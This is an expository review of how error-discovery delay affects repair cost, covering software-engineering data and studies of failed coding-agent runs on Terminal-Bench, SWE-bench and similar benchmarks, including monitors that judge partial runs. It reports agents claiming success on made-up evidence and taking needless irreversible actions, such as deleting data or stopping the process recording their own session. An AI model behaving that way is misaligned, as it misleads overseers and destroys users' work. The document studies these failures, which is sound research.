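By unit test the average had risen between 2.5 and 6 times, based on hundreds of defects. In system test, the business-software company's averages were 8 to 10 times those of the first review, based on a few dozen defects. This is still far from 40-fold, but it is a steeper rise than any in the 171 projects. Since the method of working was the same, the gap must come from the measure, from using averages instead of medians, or from the particular companies. The measure alone could explain much of it. In the third CESAW organization, which makes design software, dividing the length of one test phase by the number of defects found gives 149 minutes per defect, while the developers had logged about 7 minutes per defect.

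The averages depend heavily on a few long repairs. At the design-software company, the median defect in integration test took about 5 minutes to fix, the average 37, and the longest 1,130. At the business-software company, the median repair in system test took less than a minute, which was shorter than in code review. But three quarters of the defects removed in system test were mistakes in the test cases, which took 2.5 minutes each on average. Grouping defects by where they were found, without regard to where they came from, can therefore make design errors look quick to fix in a late phase.

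Small samples can create an apparent rise. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, gives the time per defect at the avionics company as 0.09 hours in code review and 3.94 hours in system test. The 2018 report shows that the second figure comes from a single defect, so the apparent 44-fold rise is weak support for Boehm. Evidence from after release is also sparse. The business-software tables contain only two such defects, which took 100 and 422 minutes to fix.

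A mild curve weakens the case for early checking but doesn't remove it. Shape of Code points out that people who recommend finding mistakes early tend to forget that finding them also has a cost, and that early detection can sometimes be more expensive. Users may refuse to read a requirements document but happily try out a program, and some coding mistakes show up only when the parts run together. By the avionics averages, a coding error takes about 16 minutes less to fix if a code review finds it before unit test does. An hour of review then has to catch about four such errors to save as much repair time as it takes, whereas one would be more than enough on a curve as steep as Boehm's. This leaves aside any errors that would have escaped the tests and reached a customer.

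The CESAW organizations had mixed results with static analysis, in which programs search code for errors without running it. Nichols and colleagues estimate that the tools reduced total development effort at the two companies that applied them around the time of coding and review, but increased it at the design-software company, which ran its tool during the build. Developers there spent 11,055 minutes in the phase that used the tool, but only 535 of them on logged repairs. They presumably spent the rest working out which warnings mattered. The estimates of total effort come from a model of what each company would have done without the tools, so they are less solid than the repair times.

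### Later evidence, and code written with AI

Teaching has been slow to reflect this result. Greg Wilson, who had taught the exponential curve for over twenty years, reviewed the paper by Menzies and colleagues in 2021 and changed position, but wondered how widely the finding generalizes. All four undergraduate textbooks Wilson still owned taught the exponential curve.

Researchers who cite the study tend to treat the question as open. Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on the 171-project study, count ten papers that tested the effect in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, five for it and five against. From their own data on 1,356 developers who each wrote the same ten small programs, they concluded that attention to quality early in a project keeps rework down. But each program took about an afternoon, so the data don't cover errors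 found long after they were made. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reviews both sides and concludes that the rise in cost depends on the process and the kind of system. It predicts the largest rise where an error has become part of the architecture, a contract or data already in use, but describes this as a judgment, not a measurement.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on teams that write code with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes agents proposed to software projects introduced bugs about as often as changes people proposed, or less often. This measures how often errors occur, not what they cost to fix, and it is approximate because the method recognizes a bug fix by words such as "fix" or "crash" in its description. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*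 (2026) cites an analysis of about 304,000 AI-written changes in which 24.2% of the problems that the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems that the changes introduced were matters of poor style or structure, not malfunctions. The analysis shows that many problems survive for a while, but it doesn't measure the cost of removing them.

Data on discovery delays are easier to find. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents translated a long mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, and the paper reports when three kinds of shortcut in the translation appeared and were found. One went unnoticed for 29 days. An automated reviewer flagged another on the day it appeared, but the change was accepted anyway. Part of the third took 31 days to find. The table of delays does not include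 repair effort.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) measured the cost of checking early. It had three of Anthropic's Claude models correct proposed code changes that broke a project's rules, with and without a program that checked the result. The checker raised the cost per change to roughly two to three times the original, from $0.06 to $0.17 for Sonnet 5.5, from $0.18 to $0.42 for Haiku 4.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Fable 5.1. The agents also took more steps, and in 14 to 37% of the runs they needed a second session. But at $60 an hour, even the largest of these increases would pay for less than a minute of a developer's time. If a late repair needs a person, even a mild curve would probably justify the checker. If another agent can make the late repair for a few cents, whether the checker is worth its cost depends on how much further work that agent has to redo.

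## When errors begin, become fatal and show in 1,184 failed terminal runs

How much work an agent has to redo depends on how early its errors begin and how long they stay hidden. Zhao and colleagues studied failed runs of coding agents and marked where each run went wrong, the step after which it never recovered, and where the first sign of trouble appeared. Errors tended to begin early, while the first signs tended to appear late. The runs were not repaired afterward, so the study does not directly measure how much work a late repair takes.

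### How the team marked each run

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into an isolated computer system. One task, for example, is to create a shared folder and set who may use it. Tests then inspect the final state of the system, and the agent gets no credit for anything it did along the way. The runs cover 21 systems, made by combining seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, with three agent frameworks, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output. About 71% of the runs were already public, and Zhao and colleagues produced the rest.

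The team started with 3,843 complete runs and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 systems had attempted. This left 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The team excluded another 1,197 runs that had crashed or never finished. This is reasonable, since many of them broke down for reasons unrelated to the agent. But the sample probably contains too few runs in which an agent ran out of time while struggling with an old mistake, which is a wasteful form of late discovery.

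The runs contain more than 63,000 steps, too many for people to label from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited its evidence. Two people then read each failed run independently, checked the draft and settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed closely on the three marks, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, both readers started from the same draft, so some of that agreement may come from the model.

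The decisive error is the originating error as Zhao and colleagues define it. Lock-in is the step after which the agent made no successful recovery. The first visible sign is the first outward evidence of the error, such as a failing test or an error message. The repair window is the time from the decisive error to lock-in, and the visibility lag is the time from lock-in to the first visible sign. A sign can come before lock-in, while the agent still has time to use it.

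### Early errors and late signs

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. The error had become fatal in half of the runs by about step 12, and a visible sign had appeared in half by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the mean was 42 because a minority of runs went on much longer.

Subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that a typical agent had five steps in which to repair its error. In fact the median repair window was one step. Both figures can be right, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Three invented runs are enough to reproduce the study's numbers:

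| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Repair window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 12 | 10 steps |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| C | Step 20 | Step 20 | 0 steps |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The actual recovery windows were just as uneven. In 39% of the failed runs, recovery became impossible at the same step as the decisive error. In 44%, the agent had at least three steps to recover, and 239 runs, one in five, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. An intervention five steps after the error would therefore come too late for most runs but in time for a sizable minority.

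Zhao and colleagues also write that visible signs typically emerge around ten steps after the decisive error. That figure compares the median first sign, at step 16, with the median error, at step 7, so the delay in a typical run could be shorter or longer. The median first sign also leaves out runs whose errors never surfaced before the end. Those runs have the longest discovery delays, so omitting them makes errors look easier to see than they were.

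### The silent command

The website run, in which an agent wrote every page in the wrong folder, shows what these marks mean in practice. The command that failed silently at step 2 searched for a folder named .git, which git keeps in every repository, and then moved to wherever the search led. The search probably found no such folder, in which case the command moves to the folder the agent is already in, which is valid and prints no error.

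At step 6 the agent ran git commands to get the name of the current branch and create a new one, again with no output, and began to build the site. The annotators placed lock-in at this step. Git normally prints an error outside a repository, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain why it printed none this time. The first error message came at step 23, so the repair window was four steps and the visibility lag was 17.

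Recovery still seems to have been possible after step 6. The agent could have moved its files to the right folder at step 7, at step 15 or even after git reported a problem. The run locked in because the agent never revisited its assumption. Zhao and colleagues use lock-in to mean that they observed no later recovery, and they do not claim that recovery was impossible. Another run might lock in because the agent deleted a file that nobody can restore, and it would get the same label.

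As in this case, the agent making a decisive error usually had the information it needed or could easily have got it. The annotators attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread, and this was the largest group in each of the 21 systems. Unverified assumptions alone made up 30.7% of all decisive errors. In the shared-folder task, an agent tried to use sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and the system replied that it could not find sudo. The agent's next command was to create the folder and then call sudo, written so that the shell would call sudo only if it had created the folder. The system again replied that it could not find sudo, which meant that the folder now existed in the right place. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else.

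Listing the contents of one directory would have exposed that error at step 3. Early checks help less with the 32.8% of decisive errors that the annotators attributed to missing knowledge or skill. If an agent does not know how to do a task, finding its mistake at once saves wasted steps, but the agent still needs help from a person or a stronger model to finish.

### What agents do after lock-in

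Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the other 82%, the agent carried on, and Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what took up most of the remaining steps. The last column of the table gives the median number of steps left at lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
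| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success on made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected that something was wrong, but they misdiagnosed the cause and kept trying plausible repairs. They account for more wasted steps than any other group. A large part of the waste therefore came after the agent had detected a problem, and an earlier warning would have helped these agents only if it had also identified the right cause.

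Made-up evidence appeared in 26% of the failed runs. The table's figure is lower, at 15%, because made-up evidence often accompanied another behavior that took up more steps. In 84% of the runs where it appeared, it began at lock-in or later. When an agent invents a successful result, it passes its error on to whoever reads the report, and the delay in discovering the error continues after the run ends. The study's step counts don't include that later delay.

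The waste is larger still in tokens, because the model rereads more text at each later step. If a 27-step run locks in at step 12, the 15 steps after lock-in make up 56% of the run but 81% of the text the model rereads, assuming every step adds the same amount of text and nothing shortens the history.

### Repairs that worked

Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should limit how long it spends on a repair, since continuing past the usual successful length rarely helps. But up to half of the successful repairs took more than 5 steps. About 430 successful runs included a repair, so a strict limit of 5 steps could have cut short as many as 200 of them. Setting a sensible limit would require knowing how likely a repair is to succeed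 once it has taken 6, 10 or 15 steps, which can't be worked out from the two medians.

The difference in length also comes partly from how the runs ended. A failed repair will usually be longer than a successful one, even if the two errors were equally hard to fix, because it continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps instead of stopping when the fix works.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery depends mostly on whether the agent acts on what it sees. This is probably partly true, and the website run would be an example if git had reported an error at step 6. But the comparison favors the successful runs, which never lock in, so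 a response at any point counts. Half of the failed runs had locked in by step 12, and in those a response at step 15 does not count.

### A monitor that reads only the run so far

Annotators know how a run ended, but a monitor has to judge it while it is still going. To test whether these failures could be caught as they happened, Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run and judge whether it had already passed lock-in. They cut 600 runs, half of them failed, at various points to get 2,659 partial runs. In one version of the test, the monitor was given only the task's name, and in the other it was also given the task's main requirements.

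The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero steps. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the monitor's detection rate for such errors from 3% to 22%. They made little difference to failures caused by the environment, such as a blocked resource (38% without them and 42% with them), because those failures show in the agent's own behavior.

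An alarm with a lead time of zero can still be useful. Raised at lock-in, it could have saved the steps that followed, a median of 21 when the agent was repairing the wrong problem. In a run like the website one, where the files could still be moved, it might also have led to a repair. The low catch rate is the larger problem, since more than 70% of doomed runs would have continued without an alarm.

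The 82% depends on the share of runs in the test that had failed. Suppose a monitor catches 28.8% of doomed runs and raises a false alarm on 3% of healthy ones, about the rate Zhao and colleagues found early in successful runs. If half of all runs are doomed, 91% of its alarms are right. If one run in ten is doomed, only 52% are right, so nearly half of the runs it stopped would have been healthy.

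Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain why other monitors have looked much better. Researchers usually score a monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Published monitors often reach 0.85 to 0.94, but those figures combine runs from many tasks, some harder than others. In the paper's example, an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor can reach 0.90 over these 20 runs by giving every attempt at the harder task the same high risk score and every attempt at the easier one the same low score, without using any information from the runs. It cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail.

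Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On one collection of runs the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but on another it stayed at chance throughout. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping bad runs early let an agent solve more tasks only once the monitor's score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, because each false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Spending the budget on the tasks the agent was most likely to solve worked better than stopping runs.

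Some results are more encouraging. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on how past runs ended. It reports useful advance warnings, better than those of four simpler methods in all 24 settings, though monitors tuned to warn further ahead did not always catch more failures. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), GLM-5.1 monitored an older model, GLM-4.7, as it searched the web for answers to difficult questions. At the halfway point, GLM-5.1 scored 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own stated confidence. That is better than guessing but well below the level at which stopping runs was worthwhile in the budget simulation. The halfway point of a run is also known only after the run has ended.

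### Testing lock-in by running the agent again

An annotator reading a failed run sees only the continuation that failed. If an agent had a 40% chance of recovering from some error, six runs in ten would still fail. Someone annotating one of those six could reasonably place lock-in at or just after the error, although another attempt from the same state might well have succeeded. Lock-in estimated from a single run will therefore tend to be too early, and the repair window will look too short.

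Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of recovery directly. They took 47 failed runs in which Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects, on tasks that it solved in some attempts but not others. For each run they rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many steps, restarted the agent from there, and counted how often it succeeded, using an average of 331 new attempts per run. They define the decisive step as the one with the largest fall in the chance of success, and the point of no return as the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance was, and stayed, below 15%.

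In one run, the agent's sixth step was a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts continued from before the search, and in none of 32 continued from after it. An annotator would have had trouble spotting this error because a file search looks harmless. Across the 47 runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of six steps after that. The timing of the decisive step agrees well with the early errors that Zhao and colleagues found.

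A six-step window is longer than a one-step window, as the argument about hindsight predicts, but the two studies used different tasks, models and definitions, so they are only loosely comparable. Shen and colleagues also gave each new attempt only the steps left from an original allowance of 100, and 31% of the attempts used them up. Some of their runs may have passed the point of no return because too few steps remained, not because the agent's situation was hopeless.

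Many runs may have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no one step accounted for half of the loss. For a similar reason, Rahman and colleagues exclude failures without a single decisive mistake from their analysis of first mistakes. Shen and colleagues asked a person to mark the first mistake in 30 of the failed runs, then tested ten of the marked steps. At five of them, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. This was a small test with one annotator, and a first mistake is not quite the same as a decisive error, but the result is a reason to treat the step numbers from Zhao and colleagues as approximate.

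The same experiment roughly shows the effect of delay. Shen and colleagues estimate that starting each failing run afresh at its decisive step would have raised the agent's overall success rate on these tasks from 44% to 56%, and that waiting until the point of no return would have raised it to 53%. The difference is small, perhaps because a fresh start had most of its 100 steps left in either case.

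### How much the timing reveals about cost

The pattern that Zhao and colleagues found could occur whether or not errors become much harder to repair with delay, because an agent that never notices an error won't repair it, however easy the repair would have been. The study reports how long repairs took in successful runs but not how long after each error they began, so the median length of five doesn't distinguish errors caught at once from those caught 20 steps later. The errors that agents managed to repair may also have been the easy ones.

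The length of a run limits rework. By the formula R = 1 + s × D, rework was 22 steps in the website run, and in a median run of 27 steps even starting over takes at most 27. If an immediate repair takes one step, rework alone could not reach the hundredfold ratio of Boehm's curve in runs this short. Misdiagnosis can add more steps, as it did when the agent spent 21 steps on the wrong problem.

The agents in the study are also old by the field's standards. Zhao and colleagues began collecting runs in May 2025, and their systems solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks. That month, Merrill and Shaw (2025) reported a best score of 43.2% on the first version of Terminal-Bench, by Claude Opus 4. On version 2.1, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% with Terminus 2, one of the three frameworks in the study. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a best score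 of 91.4%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

Those scores left little room to tell strong models apart, so the maintainers made the benchmark harder. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, with an eight-hour limit for each. Terminal-Bench reports that it dropped two tasks because every latest-generation model solved them in all five attempts, and that models must be rerun before their scores can be compared with those on version 3.0. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

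Current models would probably fail far less often on the tasks that Zhao and colleagues used. When they fail on the newer tasks, the timing of their errors may be different. An agent with eight hours can build on a mistake for much longer than 27 steps, though it also has more time to notice one.

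## How one mistake leads to the next in 2,518 agent runs

An agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another. Rahman and colleagues measured this effect in 2,518 runs, along with how often agents recover from a first mistake and how well other models can find it. Agents fixing software bugs usually solved the task despite a mistake, while agents doing general work at a command line usually did not.

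The runs come from three benchmarks. In 565 runs an agent fixes a reported bug in a real software project (SWE-bench), and in 102 it analyzes biological data (BixBench). The other 1,851 are from Terminal-Bench, the collection that Zhao and colleagues used. Rahman and colleagues call these "computer use", although the agent types commands rather than operating a screen. The software and computer-use runs average about 30 steps and come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks.

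### What counts as a wrong step

Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, so reading a file never counts. The decision must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. It must also lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the last condition would make recovery impossible, but they allow a later step to offset the mistake and count a run as recovered if it still solves the task.

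Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred in. That is substantial agreement, but the step identified in any given run may still be wrong.

The labels for all the other steps came from earlier collections, which Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized. One source was *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators started from the failing test in each failed run and traced each error back to the step that produced it, until they found no earlier error.

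The share of steps labeled wrong depends heavily on how annotators treat the steps after a mistake. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) mark every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The rule itself produces long streaks of wrong steps, and 63% of the steps in their failed web-research runs are labeled wrong. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on its own and label roughly a fifth of the steps wrong in computer-use runs that contain a mistake. Tracing backward from a failing test may still have linked some neighboring steps into streaks.

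### How long a streak of errors lasts

In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were therefore 11 to 14 times as frequent after a wrong step as after a correct one.

The simplest model of these numbers treats each step as either correct or wrong, and the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If this chance is a after a correct step and b after a wrong one, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average, and the long-run share of wrong steps is a/(a + 1 − b).

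| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps, by the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps that annotators labeled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The last two rows agree, but this is weak support for the model, because streaks in any sequence of steps end about as often as they begin. That alone nearly determines the share.

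Rahman and colleagues found that 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake failed. The chain cannot explain why, because it implies that a streak of errors usually ends within two or three steps. Even in computer use, a streak has only about a 0.4% chance of continuing for ten more steps. The length of the streaks also cannot explain the gap in failure rates between computer use and software. Streaks were 1.4 times as long in computer use, but runs with a first mistake failed nearly three times as often, 81% against 28%.

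The chain leaves out the condition of the work itself. If an agent writes a bad file and then builds on it sensibly, each later step can be labeled correct while the bad file stays in place. The three-state model from Wang and colleagues represents this with a contaminated state that lasts until something removes the error.

Annotators labeled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent, because nothing at the end shows that the run went wrong. The figure is less surprising given that about nine in ten steps are labeled correct anyway. Still, someone who reads only the end of a run will usually see nothing wrong, and the delay in finding the error then extends beyond the run.

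### Does the first error cause the next?

Wrong steps could follow one another because one error causes the next, or because some tasks are hard enough to produce many errors independently. Suppose no error causes another, but one run in five is so hard that 40% of its steps are wrong, compared with 2% in the other runs. A step would then be wrong 34% of the time after a wrong step and 7% of the time after a correct one. Errors would be almost five times as likely after an error only because some runs are harder than others.

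Some runs are much more prone to error than others. Annotators found no wrong step in 55% of the computer-use runs, while the rest averaged 7.5 each. With the measured rates, the chain predicts that only 19% of 31-step runs would be free of errors, or perhaps a third allowing for many shorter runs.

Runs with no wrong step make errors after a correct step look rarer. A rough correction leaves these runs out and uses the average length of runs that contain a mistake. The chance of a wrong step after a correct one then rises to about 12% in computer use and 8% in software, and the 11- to 14-fold increase shrinks to about fivefold in both. This overcorrects somewhat because it keeps only runs already known to contain an error, so the increase within a typical run is probably between fivefold and 11- to 14-fold.

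*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controlled for difficulty more carefully. Lee used a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times, and selected the cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. A tool counted as unusual for a task if no more than half of the successful runs had used it. Calling an unusual tool raised the chance that the agent's next call would also be to an unusual tool by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. This comparison also removes overall differences between runs.

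Lee's result is about unusual tools, which are not always mistakes, and it misses errors made with the usual tool, such as editing the wrong file. It also doesn't rule out that one stretch of a task is harder than the rest and leads to several unusual tool calls in a row. Still, a doubling is much less than the 11- to 14-fold increase in the raw data, and controlling for differences between runs probably explains part of the gap.

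The cleanest test of whether one mistake leads to another is to plant errors and measure the model's later accuracy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each new update separately, so an error in the earlier total did not automatically count against the next step. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Because the researchers chose where the errors went, task difficulty cannot explain the drop.

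Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Most agents now use such models, so an error that is only in the conversation may matter less today. An agent can still go wrong because an earlier error changed its files, and reasoning before each step does not repair them. The running-total task has no files to damage, so it cannot measure that effect.

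Together, the experiments suggest that errors cause further errors, but fewer than the raw figures imply. Task difficulty also matters a great deal, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed for failure monitors.

### Tests and error messages

Agents solved 72% of the software runs in which they made a mistake, even though their reasoning showed no sign of noticing the first mistake in 76% of cases. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of those runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. When a software agent breaks something, a failing test or an error message often exposes it, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks offer fewer such checks.

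The overall failure rate of 69.5% therefore depends on the mix of runs. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were computer-use runs. A sample with more software runs would have given a much lower figure.

Comparing runs with and without a mistake gives a better idea of how much harm the mistake did. The second row of the table is an estimate based on the shares of solved runs and of failed runs in which annotators found a mistake.

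| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, among runs with a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved, among runs with no labeled mistake | about 77% | about 51% |

After a first mistake, the success rate was about 5 percentage points lower in software and about 32 points lower in computer use. Harder tasks probably produce both more mistakes and more failures, so the mistake may account for only part of either drop. Even with that effect, the drop in software was small, apparently because the tests removed most of the harm.

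Noticing a mistake did not help the agents recover. In software, 76% of runs recovered whether or not the agent noticed its mistake. In computer use, 18% of runs recovered when the agent noticed and 16% when it did not. In the pooled data, agents that noticed their mistakes seem to recover less often, because they mostly did so in computer use, where recovery was rare either way.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "failure signature" for runs in which the agent never notices its first mistake, carries on regardless and fails. Among runs with a first mistake, the agent failed in 69.5%, never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, and carried on regardless in 72.6%. All three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, compared with the roughly 19% expected if they were independent.

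Other evidence also suggests that agents can notice an error without repairing it. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent detected the problem in about a third of the runs, but this never led to the removal of the faulty information. One system detected that it was repeating itself and made a new plan, but based the plan on the same false belief. Detection also depends on how explicitly the environment reports an error. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

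The contrast between software and computer use may not be due to feedback alone. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the study did not remove the tests from a software task to see whether recovery fell. Also, some of the software runs, but none of the computer-use runs, used OpenHands, an agent framework that does not record the model's reasoning. In those runs, a judge would find fewer signs that the agent noticed its mistake.

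The labels could also make recovery look more common than it is. In runs that succeeded, Li and colleagues marked "trial-and-error" steps, which the agent later reverted or replaced. If some of these became first mistakes when Rahman and colleagues standardized the labels, the agent had by definition recovered from them. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional, because the samples are smaller than in the rest of the study.

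Still, a test that runs every few steps limits how long an error goes undiscovered and how much work comes to depend on it, even if the agent would never have found the error by reasoning.

### Failures without a turning point

One early error does not explain every failed run. Annotators found no decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of all the failures. They found none in half of the software failures, 43% of the computer-use failures and 28% of the science failures.

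Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as diffuse, meaning that they built up gradually over several weak decisions. But by the study's definition, every step in a run without a first mistake is labeled correct. Some of these agents may have worked sensibly on a task that was beyond them, and others may have made errors that the annotators missed. Other studies do support the idea of gradual failure. Lee compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found that their tool use was indistinguishable through the first half of the run and diverged clearly only near the end. Most of the runs that Shen and colleagues replayed also had no single decisive step.

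If failure builds up in this way, there is no clear number of steps between the original error and its discovery, and finding one bad step sooner would not help much because there is no single step to undo. However, 343 runs solved the task despite a first mistake, and only about 780 of the 2,518 runs (31%) had both a labeled mistake and a failure.

Most of the errors that follow a first mistake are consequences of it. Rahman and colleagues had a model sort 6,967 mistakes into new ones and ones caused by an earlier mistake. New mistakes fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while faults in reasoning and planning were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (kappa = 0.64).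 If the sorting is roughly right, a rejected command late in a run is often a symptom, and its cause is more likely to be a false belief many steps earlier.

### Harm that no repair can undo

The researchers also searched every run for unsafe actions, including runs the benchmark had scored as solved, and counted 65. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). According to the model that judged them, none of these actions was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent deleted the installed packages its environment needed, and another stopped the process that was recording its own session.

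Three quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, so only a check before the action could have prevented the damage. The step labels are a poor guide to this harm, since 54% of the unsafe actions happened at steps annotators had labeled correct. A search for dangerous-looking command patterns would have missed 77% of them.

Agents rarely took irreversible, destructive actions, though the count depends on which model judged the runs. One model found such actions in 3 solved runs, and another found them in 14.

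### Finding the first mistake

To measure how hard diagnosis is, Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from 1,423 runs with 44,341 labeled steps. They say they selected these runs from the ones they analyzed, but TRAVERSE lists 600 software runs and the larger set has 565, so their counts are not fully consistent. They gave six strong models the complete runs and asked each one to identify the first wrong step by its number.

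| | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of runs with a mistake | 28 steps | 35 steps | 12 steps |
| Best model, exact step | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Best model, within three steps | 48.7% | 54.2% | 84.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer use and science. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in only 7.2% of the software runs.

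If each wrong guess wastes one repair attempt, and every new guess is as likely to be right as the last, the best models' rates imply an average of 3.7 repair attempts for a software run and 3.1 for a computer-use run. One model's repeated guesses are probably not independent, which would make the true averages higher. Approximate guesses are still useful, because going back to three steps before the model's guess removes the mistake about half the time, though it also means redoing a few sound steps.

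Longer runs appear harder to diagnose, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The science runs are short and also differ in subject from the others, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. Rahman and colleagues report that within each kind of work, the models' guesses were, on average, farthest from the right step in the longest runs. That distance would grow with length even if the models guessed at random, because a longer run has more steps to choose from.

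Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier for models to detect whether a run contains any mistake. They measure this by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flawed runs that the model catches. The best scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use, but a program that called every run flawed would score 68% and 86% because so many of the benchmark's runs contain mistakes. The models clearly beat such a program only on science, where the best model scored 80% and the program would score 54%.

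Models find errors in a run more accurately when its record is organized before they read it. Li and colleagues built a tool that sorts a run's steps into a tree and separates those that changed something from those that only gathered information. When three models searched for all the wrong steps in a run, the tool raised their F1 from 16–19% to 46–48% and cut the tokens they read by almost half. *FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depended on which, and tests the method on a different set of failed runs. Its best configurations found the exact decisive step in 46.0% of the runs that a program had generated and 29.1% of the hand-built ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

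Training may help as well. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labeled runs. Because so few steps are wrong, the reward had to discourage Scout from labeling every step as correct. A model that did so would be 100% accurate on correct steps and 0% accurate on wrong ones, for an average of 50%. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates instead of averaging them, which gives such a model zero. They report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models, including in science runs, which it never saw in training.

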